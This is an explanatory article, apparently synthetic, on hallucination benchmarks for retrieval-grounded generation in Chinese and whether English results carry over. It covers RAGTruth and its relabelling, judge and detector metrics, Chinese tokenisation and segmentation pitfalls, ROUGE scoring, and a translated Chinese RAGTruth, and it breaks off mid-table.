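# Hallucination benchmarks for retrieval-grounded generation in Chinese, and how far English results carry over

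## What is hallucination in text written from retrieved documents, and how is it measured?

When a language model writes from supplied documents, a hallucination is a statement that those documents contradict or do not support. Such errors matter when people use models to answer questions from a company's files, summarize news or describe records. Researchers have built more than twenty benchmarks (fixed test sets with a scoring rule) to measure hallucination or to test tools that detect it, and most are in English. Whether the English results also hold for Chinese depends partly on what each benchmark counts as an error.

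A short example makes the main distinction visible. The passage below condenses one in Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Survey of Hallucination Detection Methods for Large Language Models*, a Chinese-language review:

三维超声检查宜在妊娠20至32周进行，其中24至30周的图像质量最佳。
(Three-dimensional ultrasound is advisable between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy; image quality is best in weeks 24 to 30.)

Suppose a user asks when the images are clearest, and take the passage to be medically correct. Here are three possible answers:

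| Answer | In English | Faithful to the passage? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 妊娠24至30周图像质量最佳。 | Image quality is best in weeks 24 to 30. | Yes | Yes |
| 妊娠20至32周图像质量最佳。 | Image quality is best in weeks 20 to 32. | No, it contradicts the passage | No |
| 妊娠24至30周图像质量最佳，而且检查没有电离辐射。 | Image quality is best in weeks 24 to 30, and the scan involves no ionising radiation. | No, it adds to the passage | Yes |

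The remark about radiation is true, but a reader could not confirm it from the passage. Faithfulness is agreement with the supplied source, whether or not the source is right, while factuality is agreement with the real world. If the passage had a misprint, say weeks 34 to 40, an answer that repeated it would be faithful but false. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, formalizes the distinction by classifying a statement as supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to some body of evidence. For faithfulness the evidence is the supplied text, and for factuality it is world knowledge at a given date.

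Chinese has matching terms, 忠诚幻觉 (faithfulness hallucination) and 事实幻觉 (factuality hallucination), but usage varies. Li and colleagues prefer their own scheme, in which 外部依赖性幻觉 (external dependency hallucination) covers both misreporting a sound document and accurately repeating a wrong one. A faithfulness benchmark would penalise only the misreporting. Anyone comparing Chinese and English figures therefore has to check how each source defines its terms.

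*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defends the strict rule, which penalises even a true statement if the retrieved documents don't support it. Its example is a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. The answer varies between plans and changes over time, so only the company's current documents can settle it, and a model's recollection is of little use even when it happens to be right. Some benchmarks are more lenient. FaithBench, an English summarisation benchmark, lets annotators mark a hallucination as benign.

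### Retrieval and the three tasks

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way of supplying the documents. A search component finds passages in a collection that are relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model generates an answer from the question and the passages. The search may return irrelevant or incomplete passages, or the model may misrepresent good ones. A faithfulness test uses passages chosen in advance, so that only the model's answer varies.

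Most testing uses three tasks. In question answering, the model has to answer a question from the passages it is given. In summarisation, it shortens a document. In data-to-text generation, it turns a table or database record into prose, such as a restaurant's entry with fields for parking, music and opening hours. If the parking field is empty, nobody recorded whether the restaurant has parking, but the model may still write that it has none.

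### The parts of a benchmark, and RAGTruth

A benchmark needs source texts, model outputs based on them, labels marking which outputs (or which parts of them) are unfaithful, and a score computed from the labels. The usual English reference point is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus that other researchers have since translated into Chinese. The ultrasound error above is one of the examples printed in the paper.

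The benchmark uses 2,965 inputs across three tasks. Question answering has 989 everyday questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries, with three retrieved passages each. Summarisation has 943 news articles, and data-to-text has 1,033 business records from the review site Yelp, with up to three customer reviews attached. Six models from 2023 (two from OpenAI, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B) each wrote one response per input, 17,790 in all. Two annotators independently marked the exact words in each response that the source did not support, and a third reviewed the cases where they differed considerably. The annotators classified each marked span as either a conflict with the source or a "baseless" addition to it, and as either evident or subtle.

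The annotators found 14,289 such spans, and 43.1% of responses contained at least one. The rate was 29.1% for question answering, about 30% for summaries, and 68.6% for data-to-text. The data-to-text figure includes cases where a model treated an empty field as a "no", which Niu and colleagues counted as hallucination. They gave those spans one tag and additions that may be true another, so that users with a looser definition can exclude them. Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts, especially in question answering, so the totals can change considerably depending on whether true but unsupported statements are counted.

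Labels can apply to a whole answer, a sentence or a span. A label for the whole answer can be derived from span labels, but not the reverse, because an answer-level label does not show where the error is.

Labels can also come from people or models, and both make mistakes. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators to check English answers against long documents. Individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so the team collected up to six votes per item. A commercial language model labelled the same material with 74.9% accuracy.

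### Scores for generators and scores for judges

The figures reported from such data measure two different things, which are easy to confuse. Some measure how much the generator, the model that wrote the answers, hallucinates. The simplest of these is the hallucination rate, the share of outputs with at least one hallucination. Across all of RAGTruth, it ranges from 13.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 65.9% for Mistral 7B. Longer responses have more room for error, so Niu and colleagues also report density, the number of hallucinated spans per hundred words.

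Other figures rate the checker. This may be a judge, a general language model prompted to decide whether an output is faithful, or a detector, a smaller model trained for the purpose. Benchmarks for checkers, among them the bilingual Bi'anBench, compare the checker's verdicts with the labels:

- Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the checker classifies correctly.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really contain a hallucination.
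- Recall is the share of hallucinated outputs that the checker flags.
- F1 combines the last two: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 30 of 100 answers are hallucinated and a judge flags 40, 24 of them correctly, its precision is 24/40, or 60%, its recall is 24/30, or 80%, and its F1 is 69%. Its accuracy is 78%, only 8 points above the 70% that a judge would get by flagging nothing. For this reason, most researchers report F1 when hallucinations are rare.

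On RAGTruth, GPT-4-turbo as a judge caught 97.9% of the hallucinated answers, but only 46.9% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated, for an F1 of 63.4%. A Llama 2 13B model that Niu and colleagues fine-tuned on the corpus reached an F1 of 78.7%. When the models had to find the exact hallucinated spans, F1 dropped to 28.3% for GPT-4-turbo and 52.7% for the fine-tuned Llama.

Some of that drop reflects disagreement among annotators more than the models' performance. Belikova and Rykov took English answers that several people had marked and scored each annotator against the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.65 when they counted overlapping characters and 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly. Annotators who agree on an error's general location still disagree about where it starts and ends, so a span score is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

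The source of the labels also affects the score. Chen and colleagues tested a judge whose prompt included three worked examples. Its F1 was 0.929 against labels assigned by a language model, but 0.692 against human labels. Judges and the models that assign labels evidently make many of the same mistakes, so a benchmark with machine labels will overstate a machine judge's accuracy.

### Perturbed examples and natural errors

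Collecting a model's own errors is slow. They are infrequent and unpredictable, they differ from model to model, and someone has to find them. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) lists these reasons for the common alternative, which is to insert an error into a correct text. The benchmark maker then knows exactly where the error is and can produce as many as needed. HaluEval used a related method, in which a model is told to write a wrong answer. Other designs fall between collecting errors and creating them, such as withholding the passage a model needs and collecting whatever it writes instead.

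Errors created deliberately for a benchmark look different from those that models make spontaneously. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter detector separately on each of several English benchmarks. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth's question answering and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, their own collection of natural errors.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) shows that wording alone can reveal which answers in HaluEval are labelled as hallucinated. It reports results as AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A crude comparison of the words in the wrong answer with those in the reference answer, with no access to the model being tested, reached 0.98 on HaluEval but about 0.50 on two benchmarks of freely generated answers. A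 high score on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that a detector can check a claim against a source.

Training on perturbed examples can evidently still help a detector find real errors, at least when missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm. Testing only on such examples is harder to defend. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific peer reviews, a detector trained only on injected errors found all 20 genuine ones in a set of 1,161 real reviews. Its false-positive rate was 22.1%, which amounts to roughly 250 false alarms if the rate applies per review.

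### What relabelling RAGTruth revealed

RAGTruth's errors are natural, but its labels are incomplete. This first emerged when Blue Guardrails re-annotated 408 of its question-answering and summarisation responses to create *ragtruth-plus-plus*, usually written RAGTruth++. According to Yu and colleagues, the number of marked spans in those responses rose from 86 to 865.

Yu and colleagues rechecked 2,675 responses from RAGTruth's test set, covering all three tasks, and named the result RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model disagreed with the original label on 1,546 responses (58%), and two authors reviewed each of those by hand. The revised labels mark 1.68 times as many responses as hallucinated and 3.1 times as many spans. Of the responses that previously had no marked hallucinations, 676 now have at least one.

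Unsupported generalisations were the largest group of missed errors, at 39% of the new spans. Another 25% were errors of number or logic. In one example, 100 people were ill in the source (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the summary had "100 passengers and 5 crew". In 18%, the model presented a tentative inference as fact. A further 8% seem to come from the model's prior knowledge, as when a plaintiff named Joe Doe becomes John Doe.

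The original annotators agreed with each other on 91.8% of responses, but two people can overlook the same error. Missing labels also distort detectors' scores, because when a detector correctly flags an unlabeled error, the flag is counted as a false positive. This may explain some of GPT-4-turbo's poor precision on the original corpus. Detectors trained on incomplete labels may also learn to miss the same errors. LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, had a precision of 0.921 on RAGTruth++ but a recall of only 0.233.

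The new labels should also be treated with some caution. A language model chose which RAGTruth-Enhance cases people rechecked, so errors that both the model and the first annotators missed probably remain, although a spot check of 70 unflagged responses found over 98% correctly labelled. The reviewers had developed a detector that performs best on the revised data. But these problems don't account for the tenfold rise in hallucinated spans on RAGTruth++, so absolute hallucination rates from the original corpus are best read as lower bounds.

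### Comparing two orderings

Even an incomplete set of labels could rank the models correctly, and the ranking is often what matters to someone choosing a model. Two standard measures of rank correlation show how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (exact reversal) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). Researchers also use one of these, Spearman's, to check automatic metrics against human judgement, which Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) treat as the gold standard in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*.

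Kendall's tau works on pairs. For n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Let C be the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Spearman's rho works on the difference d between a model's rank in one test and its rank in the other. Again without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Four of RAGTruth's generators serve as an example, with hallucination rates computed from the counts that Niu and colleagues give for two of the tasks:

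| Generator | Question answering (rank) | Summarisation (rank) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.6% (1) | 5.7% (1) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% (2) | 65.4% (4) | −2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3% (3) | 31.3% (2) | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.6% (4) | 46.0% (3) | 1 |

Four of the six pairs keep their order. The other two flip because Mistral is ahead of the two Llama models in question answering but behind them in summarisation. So τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The squared rank differences sum to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.40. With all six of RAGTruth's generators, τ is 0.60 and ρ is 0.77.

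Tau and rho are unreliable when only a few models are compared. Two random orderings of four models reach a tau of 0.33 or more 37.5% of the time. Both measures also ignore the size of the gaps between models. Mistral leads Llama 2 13B by two points in question answering, which is within sampling error for 989 answers each, and trails it by 34 points in summarisation, but tau and rho use only the order. They also ignore the overall rate of hallucination. If every model hallucinated twice as often in Chinese as in English, both would be 1 even though no model's score had carried over.

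The same calculation works for judges and detectors, using F1 instead of the hallucination rate. Chen and colleagues ran six checking methods on HaluEval and RAGTruth, which are both in English. The fine-tuned detector came first on both, but the order of the other five was nearly reversed, and tau across all six is −0.2. So when a Chinese benchmark and an English one rank judges differently, the cause may be how their makers obtained the errors, with language playing little or no part.

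## How does written Chinese affect the errors and the way they are counted?

Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a model can misread where a word in the source begins and ends, and scoring software made for English can count the wrong units. Researchers have measured several of these effects, but mostly with short prompts and no retrieved documents.

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary starting from single bytes (a common Chinese character takes three). It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges the pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. The tokeniser then applies the same merges to new text in the same order.

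In English, the tokeniser normally cuts the text at spaces before it merges anything, so a token can't join two words. Chinese offers no such places to cut. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (2026) prints the result for a passage about the League of Nations, using a tokeniser with 64,000 entries:

第一次世界大战 | 后由 | 伍德 | 罗 | 威尔逊 | 为 | 国际联盟 | 成立的 | 合理 | 化 | 开始
(First World War | after-by | Wood- | -row | Wilson | for | League of Nations | established | rational | -ise | begin)

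"First World War" is a single token, while 后由 combines "after" and "by" in one token and Woodrow is split into two. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such mismatches are in 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia entries, using the widely used program jieba to mark word boundaries. Between 14% (Gemma) and 25% (Hunyuan) of the boundaries fell inside a token. A larger Chinese vocabulary didn't necessarily help. Llama 3 has 4,301 Chinese tokens and Hunyuan has 45,131, but their rates were almost the same.

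### One string, two readings

Finding the words in a Chinese sentence is a separate task from tokenisation, known as word segmentation, and some strings allow more than one answer. A standard example is 南京市长江大桥:

| Split | Word by word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 南京市 / 长江 / 大桥 | Nanjing City / Yangtze River / bridge | The Nanjing Yangtze River Bridge |
| 南京 / 市长 / 江大桥 | Nanjing / mayor / Jiang Daqiao | Jiang Daqiao, mayor of Nanjing |

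The difference comes from the fourth character, 长, which can begin 长江 (Yangtze) or end 市长 (mayor). On its own, the string normally refers to the bridge. But *Incorporating Uncertain Segmentation Information into Chinese NER for Social Media Text* (2020) gives a sentence in which the string is followed by 调研 (is investigating), so "mayor" is the correct reading.

Written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a model can misread a phrase by dividing it in the wrong place. For example, 南京市长江大桥 means "Nanjing Yangtze River Bridge" when divided as 南京市/长江大桥, but can be read as "Nanjing mayor Jiang Daqiao" when divided as 南京市长/江大桥. If a news item says that the bridge will close for repairs and a model's summary attributes the closure to Mayor Jiang Daqiao, the summary has invented a person, and any faithfulness benchmark should count that as a hallucination. A judge that divides the source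 in the same way might miss the error.

Sentences without names can also be misread. *Exploring Lexical, Syntactic, and Semantic Features for Chinese Textual Entailment* (2015) gives the example 研究生命還有多少年, which can mean either "How many more years can someone do research?" or "How many more years will a graduate student live?" Most native speakers find the first reading much more natural.

Human readers can usually tell from context how to split an ambiguous string into words, but software does so less reliably. *ERAS* (Li and Hao, 2024) tests this weakness with 203,944 generated pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair contains a locally ambiguous string, and the other replaces it with an unambiguous paraphrase. Jieba split 92.3% of the unambiguous strings correctly but only 68.9% of the ambiguous ones. The best neural segmenter tested scored 94.4% on the unambiguous strings and 88.6%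 on the ambiguous ones.

Li and Hao also tested sentiment classifiers that read one character at a time, so no tokeniser could have joined the wrong characters. Words that appear only when the text is split wrongly still influenced the classifiers' predictions. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from how models interpret ambiguous Chinese, regardless of the tokeniser.

### Sentences built to mislead the tokeniser

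The experiment closest to grounded generation is in *Tokenization Matters!* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Each prompt has a sentence and a question that the sentence answers, so a wrong answer is also unfaithful to the source. However, the experiment has no search step, and the source is only one sentence long.

One of the sentences is 韩国家电网购的销量逐年递增 (online sales of South Korean home appliances rise every year), and the question is which products it mentions. The correct words are 韩国 (South Korea), 家电 (home appliances) and 网购 (online shopping). But the string also contains 国家电网 (China's State Grid company), which overlaps all three.

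Wang and colleagues wrote 44 Chinese items by hand, eleven for each of four models' vocabularies. GPT-4o got 61.4% of them wrong, and GPT-4 got 50% wrong. For a larger set, Wang and colleagues drew 8,000 word pairs from Qwen-7B's vocabulary, had GPT-4 write a sentence around each pair, and filtered the results down to 231. GPT-4o got 32.5% of these wrong, and ERNIE-3.5 had the lowest error rate, at 22.1%.

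These error rates don't represent everyday use, because the automatic filter favoured items that models get wrong. It kept an item only if the misleading word appeared as a token in both the sentence and a model's answer. Models can make these errors in English too. Wang and colleagues wrote 14 English items, and GPT-4o got 64.3% of them wrong. Many of these items run words together, as in "randomestically" for "ran domestically", whereas ordinary English text has spaces between words.

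The results also leave some doubt about how much the tokeniser contributes to the errors. Qwen-7B-Chat and Qwen1.5-72B-Chat have the same Chinese vocabulary, yet in local tests the smaller model was wrong on 80.1% of the 231 items and the larger on 40.3%. Wang and colleagues found that both models had received the same incorrect split on the items that only the larger model got right, so a stronger model can apparently often recover from an incorrect split.

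Later studies tested the tokeniser's role more directly by keeping the text the same and changing only how it was split into tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance across 20 benchmarks when they split the prompt at random. Its score on DROP, an English test of questions about a supplied passage, fell by less than a point.

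*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) extended the test to 27 languages. Many were less robust than English, but Chinese was barely affected. On multiple-choice science questions, accuracy in Chinese was 86.9% with the normal split and 87.4% or 86.7% with alternative splits of almost the same length. These questions come without a source text. On MLQA, a passage-based test, Qwen3-8B lost 12% of its score with random splits and Llama-3.1-8B lost 24%, but those figures are averages over languages, and the loss in Chinese could be much larger or smaller.

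The two sets of results are compatible. Splitting an ordinary sentence at random rarely produces a different word that also makes sense, but Wang and colleagues chose sentences in which a wrong split does. Wrong splits are probably a real but uncommon cause of unfaithful answers in Chinese, and a weaker one in better models. A paired test such as MSumBench, which covers summaries in English and Chinese, can't isolate this cause because the models' training data also differ between the two languages.

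A separate problem can arise when a prompt ends partway through a Chinese token. Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to repeat a Chinese sentence and supplied the beginning of the repetition. The model continued correctly 93.9% of the time when the supplied text stopped at a token boundary, but only 15.4% of the time when it stopped at the end of a word that fell inside a token. For example, 是一个 (is a) is a single token, so after 它是 (it is) the model skipped 一个 (a) and wrote "archipelago". Some of the wrong continuations meant the same as the right one, but the pattern also appeared in translation from English, where the model has a source text to follow.

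Ordinary chat use avoids the problem because special markers separate the user's prompt from the reply. It could still affect a benchmark that gives the model the first words of an answer to complete. For such prompts, a sampling method that considers every token sequence consistent with the prompt raised accuracy on the repetition task to 100%.

### Faulty tokens in GPT vocabularies

Some Chinese tokens are what researchers call glitch tokens: strings that were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in later training, so the model learned little about what they mean. GPT-4o's vocabulary has many, because the Chinese text used to build it evidently included a lot of spam. One example is 微信公众号天天中彩票 (WeChat official account: win the lottery every day).

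In *Problematic Tokens*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) picked 166 Chinese tokens of different lengths from this vocabulary and asked GPT-4o to write a sentence with each. Human raters judged 34.9% of the sentences completely unrelated to the token. For the lottery token, GPT-4o wrote about learning to use new vocabulary. When Yang and colleagues split the tokens into shorter words, the share fell to 0.6%. This is good evidence that the long tokens caused the failures, although the split prompts also had semicolons between the words.

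*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined GPT-4o's whole vocabulary. A panel of experts labelled 773 (46.6%) of its Chinese tokens longer than two characters as polluted, mostly by gambling and pornography. GPT-4o could explain 43.7% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88.0% of normal ones, and could repeat 54.2%, compared with 96.0%. GPT-4-turbo, which has an older vocabulary without these tokens, repeated every string correctly.

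The problem has continued since GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have the same vocabulary. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), which inspects model weights, reports a cluster of Chinese lottery spam among the suspected glitch tokens of gpt-oss-120b. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, though not specifically Chinese ones. Their repair replaces a faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text. It fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens across all scripts in ten open-weight models, without changing the models.

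None of these experiments supplied a document, but the repetition test is still relevant because a model that can't copy a string from its prompt can't quote it from a source either. Zhang and colleagues found such strings on a Chinese news page in a public training corpus. The page had normal text in the middle and spam at the top and bottom, including 67 occurrences of one gambling token. A search tool could pass a page like that to a model, but it is an open question whether the spam would make the rest of the answer less faithful.

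Any harm from polluted tokens would differ between models. Only 1.0% of the long Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary are polluted, and 0.17% in DeepSeek's. Faulty tokens could therefore lower GPT models' scores in Chinese without affecting their English scores or their Chinese competitors, which could change a ranking. The effect is likely to be small on clean documents.

### Word-overlap scores

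The effects on scoring are easier to establish, since many follow from the scoring rule. ROUGE, a family of scores common in summarisation, measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary, so a tokeniser must first split both texts into words. The default tokeniser in the usual Python package keeps only Latin letters and digits, so it discards Chinese characters. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns that the Hugging Face version can return zero or nearly zero for text in non-Latin scripts unless the user supplies a tokeniser.

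A score of zero at least looks suspicious. Text with digits in it can produce a plausible score that is just as meaningless. Consider two short summaries, each with its own reference:

- The first reference is 2024年销售额增长12% (sales rose 12% in 2024), and the summary is 2024年销售额下降12% (sales fell 12% in 2024).
- The second reference is 销售额增长 (sales increased), and the summary is 销售额上升 (sales went up).

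ROUGE-1, the version that counts single units, gives these F1 scores if each number counts as one unit:

| Units compared | "Fell" for "rose" | "Went up" for "increased" |
|---|---|---|
| Default: letters and digits only | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Chinese characters | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Chinese words | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With the default setting, the contradiction gets a perfect score because only "2024" and "12" are left to compare. A suitable tokeniser removes the extreme scores, but the contradiction still scores higher than the accurate paraphrase. ROUGE measures similarity of wording, so it cannot test faithfulness, whichever units it compares.

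The choice of units also makes published scores hard to compare. *mLongT5* (2023), which describes a multilingual model for long texts, compares the model's results on the news dataset XL-Sum with those of an older model, mT5. For Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the mLongT5 scores use that model's own tokeniser. On ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring units, the base version of mLongT5 is 3.8 points below mT5 in Arabic but 4.0 points above it in simplified Chinese, although its Chinese ROUGE-1 is slightly lower. The change of tokeniser may well explain that gain.

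Human ratings in other languages support this. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) reports that in highly inflected languages such as Hebrew and Arabic, a better tokeniser moved the correlation between ROUGE-L and human ratings from −0.23 to 0.08, which removed the negative correlation but left almost no correlation at all. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) relies mainly on a language-model judge and reports ROUGE only so that others can compare results.

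Segmentation mistakes also affect Chinese scores based on whole words, a problem that counting characters avoids. If jieba splits the same seven characters into words that refer to a bridge in the reference but to a mayor in the summary, the two have no words in common even though their text is identical.

### English checkers, sentence splitting and large numbers

Three other problems are plausible from the way the tools work, but the experiments described here did not measure them in grounded Chinese text.

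The first concerns English fact-checkers built on T5, a Google language model, such as one version of MiniCheck. T5's original vocabulary comes from English, German, French and Romanian text, so most Chinese characters should be encoded as the same "unknown" token. A checker with this vocabulary could compare the digits in a Chinese source and summary, but it could not distinguish 增长 (rose) from 下降 (fell), and it would still return a score. Anyone planning to use such a checker can first encode a few Chinese sentences and count the unknown tokens. T5's multilingual successor, mT5, covers Chinese.

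Many checkers score one sentence at a time, so their results depend on how the text is split. English splitters often look for a full stop followed by a space, but the Chinese full stop is a different character (。) and has no space after it. A splitter that misses it will treat a whole paragraph as one sentence. If one sentence in a five-sentence summary is unfaithful, the measured rate of unfaithful sentences is 20% when the splitter works and 100% when it fails. Multilingual splitters, including one released with *XL-HeadTags* (2024), can avoid this problem.

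Large numbers are a particular concern in data-to-text generation. English groups digits in threes, while Chinese counts in units of 万 (ten thousand) and 亿 (a hundred million). If a table gives 320,000,000, then 3.2亿 is faithful and 32亿 is ten times too large. A checker that looks for matching digits would reject both, and a judge that took 亿 to mean "billion" would reject 3.2亿.

Related evidence suggests that models are sensitive to how digits are grouped. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B added and subtracted ten-digit numbers with 36.5% accuracy when the tokeniser grouped digits in threes from the left, and 70.2% when it grouped them from the right, as commas do in English. The task involved no Chinese and no documents, so it only suggests that converting between the Chinese and English number systems may be error-prone.

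### Scoring a marked span

The choice between characters and tokens also affects span scores. Suppose a source says that a shop delivers within 48 hours, and a model writes 二十四小时 (24 hours). An annotator marks the three incorrect characters, 二十四. The detector labels whole tokens, and its tokeniser treats 二十四小时 as a single token, so it can mark either all five characters or none, and it marks all five.

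| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3/5 | 3/3 | 0.75 |
| Tokens, if the annotator's span counts every token it touches | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1.00 |
| Exact boundaries | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0.00 |

The detector found the right error in each case. Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual contest in finding hallucinated spans, uses another character-based measure. It divides the number of characters that both the detector and the annotator marked by the number that either marked. Here the score is 3/5, or 0.60. In English, the space in "24 hours" would normally let the detector mark the number alone and score 1.00 under every rule.

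Even character scores are not directly comparable between the languages, because each Chinese character carries more meaning. If a detector marks one character too many, its overlap on 二十四 is 3/4, or 0.75. The same mistake on "twenty-four", which has eleven characters including the hyphen, gives 11/12, or 0.92. A lower span score in Chinese may therefore reflect shorter spans and coarser tokens, even when the detector finds just as many errors.

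## What changes when an English benchmark is translated into Chinese?

Labels are the expensive part of a hallucination benchmark, and translation lets a benchmark maker reuse them. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina et al., 2025) roughly estimates that human labels for RAGTruth's question-answering data cost $3,000. Translating the whole corpus into another language took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Translation also keeps the content the same, so a gap between English and Chinese scores can't come from harder documents or different topics, though it can still come from the translation.

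The main Chinese example is a translation of RAGTruth, an English corpus with marked hallucinations. The developers of LettuceDetect, an open-source hallucination detector, translated RAGTruth into Chinese and five European languages, and KRLabsOrg's *LettuceDetect Goes Multilingual* describes how they did it.

### Carrying the labels across

RAGTruth stores each label as a position, such as characters 267 to 318 of an answer. Those numbers mean nothing after translation, so the developers used tags instead:

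1. **Tag.** A script puts a tag on either side of each unsupported span in the English answer, and merges spans that overlap. An example in Verdha (2025), in *Multilingual Hallucination Detection for RAG Applications*, a thesis that LettuceDetect's developers supervised, has three overlapping labels on one false claim about a restaurant's parking. They become a single label.
2. **Translate.** Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, translates the answer under instructions to keep every tag and add none. A separate prompt translates the question and source.
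3. **Extract.** A script finds where the tags ended up and stores the new positions in RAGTruth's format.
4. **Train.** The developers fine-tune EuroBERT, a model pretrained on 15 languages. It reads the source, question and answer together and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. Neighbouring tokens above 0.5 form a predicted span.

Chinese word order makes the second step harder. A phrase that follows a noun in English usually comes before it in Chinese, so "a café **with a garden**" becomes 一家**带花园的**咖啡馆, and the tags have to move with the phrase. The prompt also requires the same number of tags as in the English, so if Chinese word order splits a tagged phrase in two, Gemma has to either tag supported words in between or leave part of the phrase untagged.

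This procedure reuses the answers as well as the labels. The Chinese answers are translations of what six models wrote in English in 2023, so Chinese RAGTruth can be used to test judges and detectors but can't be used to measure how often a model hallucinates when it writes Chinese. To measure that, a benchmark maker can translate only the documents, as in MSumBench, but the new answers that models write in Chinese then need new labels.

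### The Chinese scores

KRLabsOrg trained detectors with 210 million and 610 million parameters for each language. For comparison, the developers prompted GPT-4.1-mini to list the unsupported parts of each answer. These are the results for whole answers, in per cent, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

| Language | Larger detector (610M), F1 | Smaller detector (210M), F1 | Judge, precision | Judge, recall | Judge, F1 |
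|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 77.27 | 74.41 | 43.97 | 95.55 | 60.23 |
| German | 74.95 | 66.70 | 44.82 | 95.02 | 60.91 |
| Italian | 74.71 | 65.93 | 44.87 | 95.55 | 61.06 |
| Spanish | 73.25 | 71.38 | 46.56 | 94.59 | 62.40 |
| French | 73.13 | 65.70 | 46.45 | 94.91 | 62.37 |
| Polish | 73.05 | 66.46 | 42.92 | 95.76 | 59.27 |

For every 100 Chinese answers labelled as hallucinated, the larger detector found 76 and raised about 20 false alarms. GPT-4.1-mini found 96 but raised about 122 false alarms.

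The English scores are slightly higher than the Chinese ones. Verdha lists an F1 of 79.22% for the larger English LettuceDetect model and 63.4% for GPT-4-turbo. But the English detector is built on ModernBERT instead of EuroBERT, and the English comparison uses a different GPT model as the judge, so the gap of two or three points can't be attributed to language. In all seven languages, a fine-tuned detector beats a prompted GPT model by a wide margin.

 

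The true margin may be smaller, because RAGTruth's missing labels carry over into every translation. If the Chinese version is missing labels at the rate Yu and colleagues found in the English test set, the annotators missed about 68 answers for every 100 they labelled. The detector flags only 96 answers per 100 labelled ones. Even if every flag were right, it would find 57% of all 168, for an F1 of 73%. GPT-4.1-mini would overtake it if about two-thirds of the missed answers were among its 122 apparent false alarms.

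The overall scores also average over large differences between tasks. In German, the 610M detector's F1 was 87.49% on data-to-text, 64.64% on question answering and 42.90% on summaries, where GPT-4.1-mini scored 46.73%. The detector's overall F1 dropped to 50.04% when scored on exact spans. *LettuceDetect Goes Multilingual* gives no such breakdown for Chinese, and misplaced tags would distort span scores the most.

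### A manual check in German only

The developers reviewed 300 translated examples by hand, all in German. Verdha reports that most translations were correct, but all 100 data-to-text examples needed repairs. Gemma had translated the customer reviews but left much of the business record in English, especially field names and single-word values.

After the repairs, the 610M detector's F1 on the data-to-text examples fell from 92.68% to 80.30%. Its precision and recall imply that false alarms rose from 4 to 17 among the 38 answers with no labelled hallucination. According to Verdha, the score fell because the training data had the same fault and the detector had adapted to it. The detector still beat GPT-4.1-mini across all 300 repaired examples, by 71.79% to 58.90%.

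KRLabsOrg reports no such check for Chinese, so it is unknown how many labels still fit or how many tags are misplaced. The Chinese business records may also be half in English. It is also unclear why the Chinese detectors have the highest F1 of the six languages. Gemma may translate well into Chinese, but it produced both the training and the test data, so the detectors may also have learned regularities in its Chinese that other Chinese text lacks.

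### When a label no longer fits

A reused label is correct only if the translation preserves the relation between the answer and its source. Two translations can each be acceptable and still change that relation, as in this constructed example, with the labelled word in bold:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The company closed its warehouse in May. | 公司于五月关闭了仓库。 |
| Answer | The company closed its **warehouses** in May. | 公司于五月关闭了**仓库**。 |

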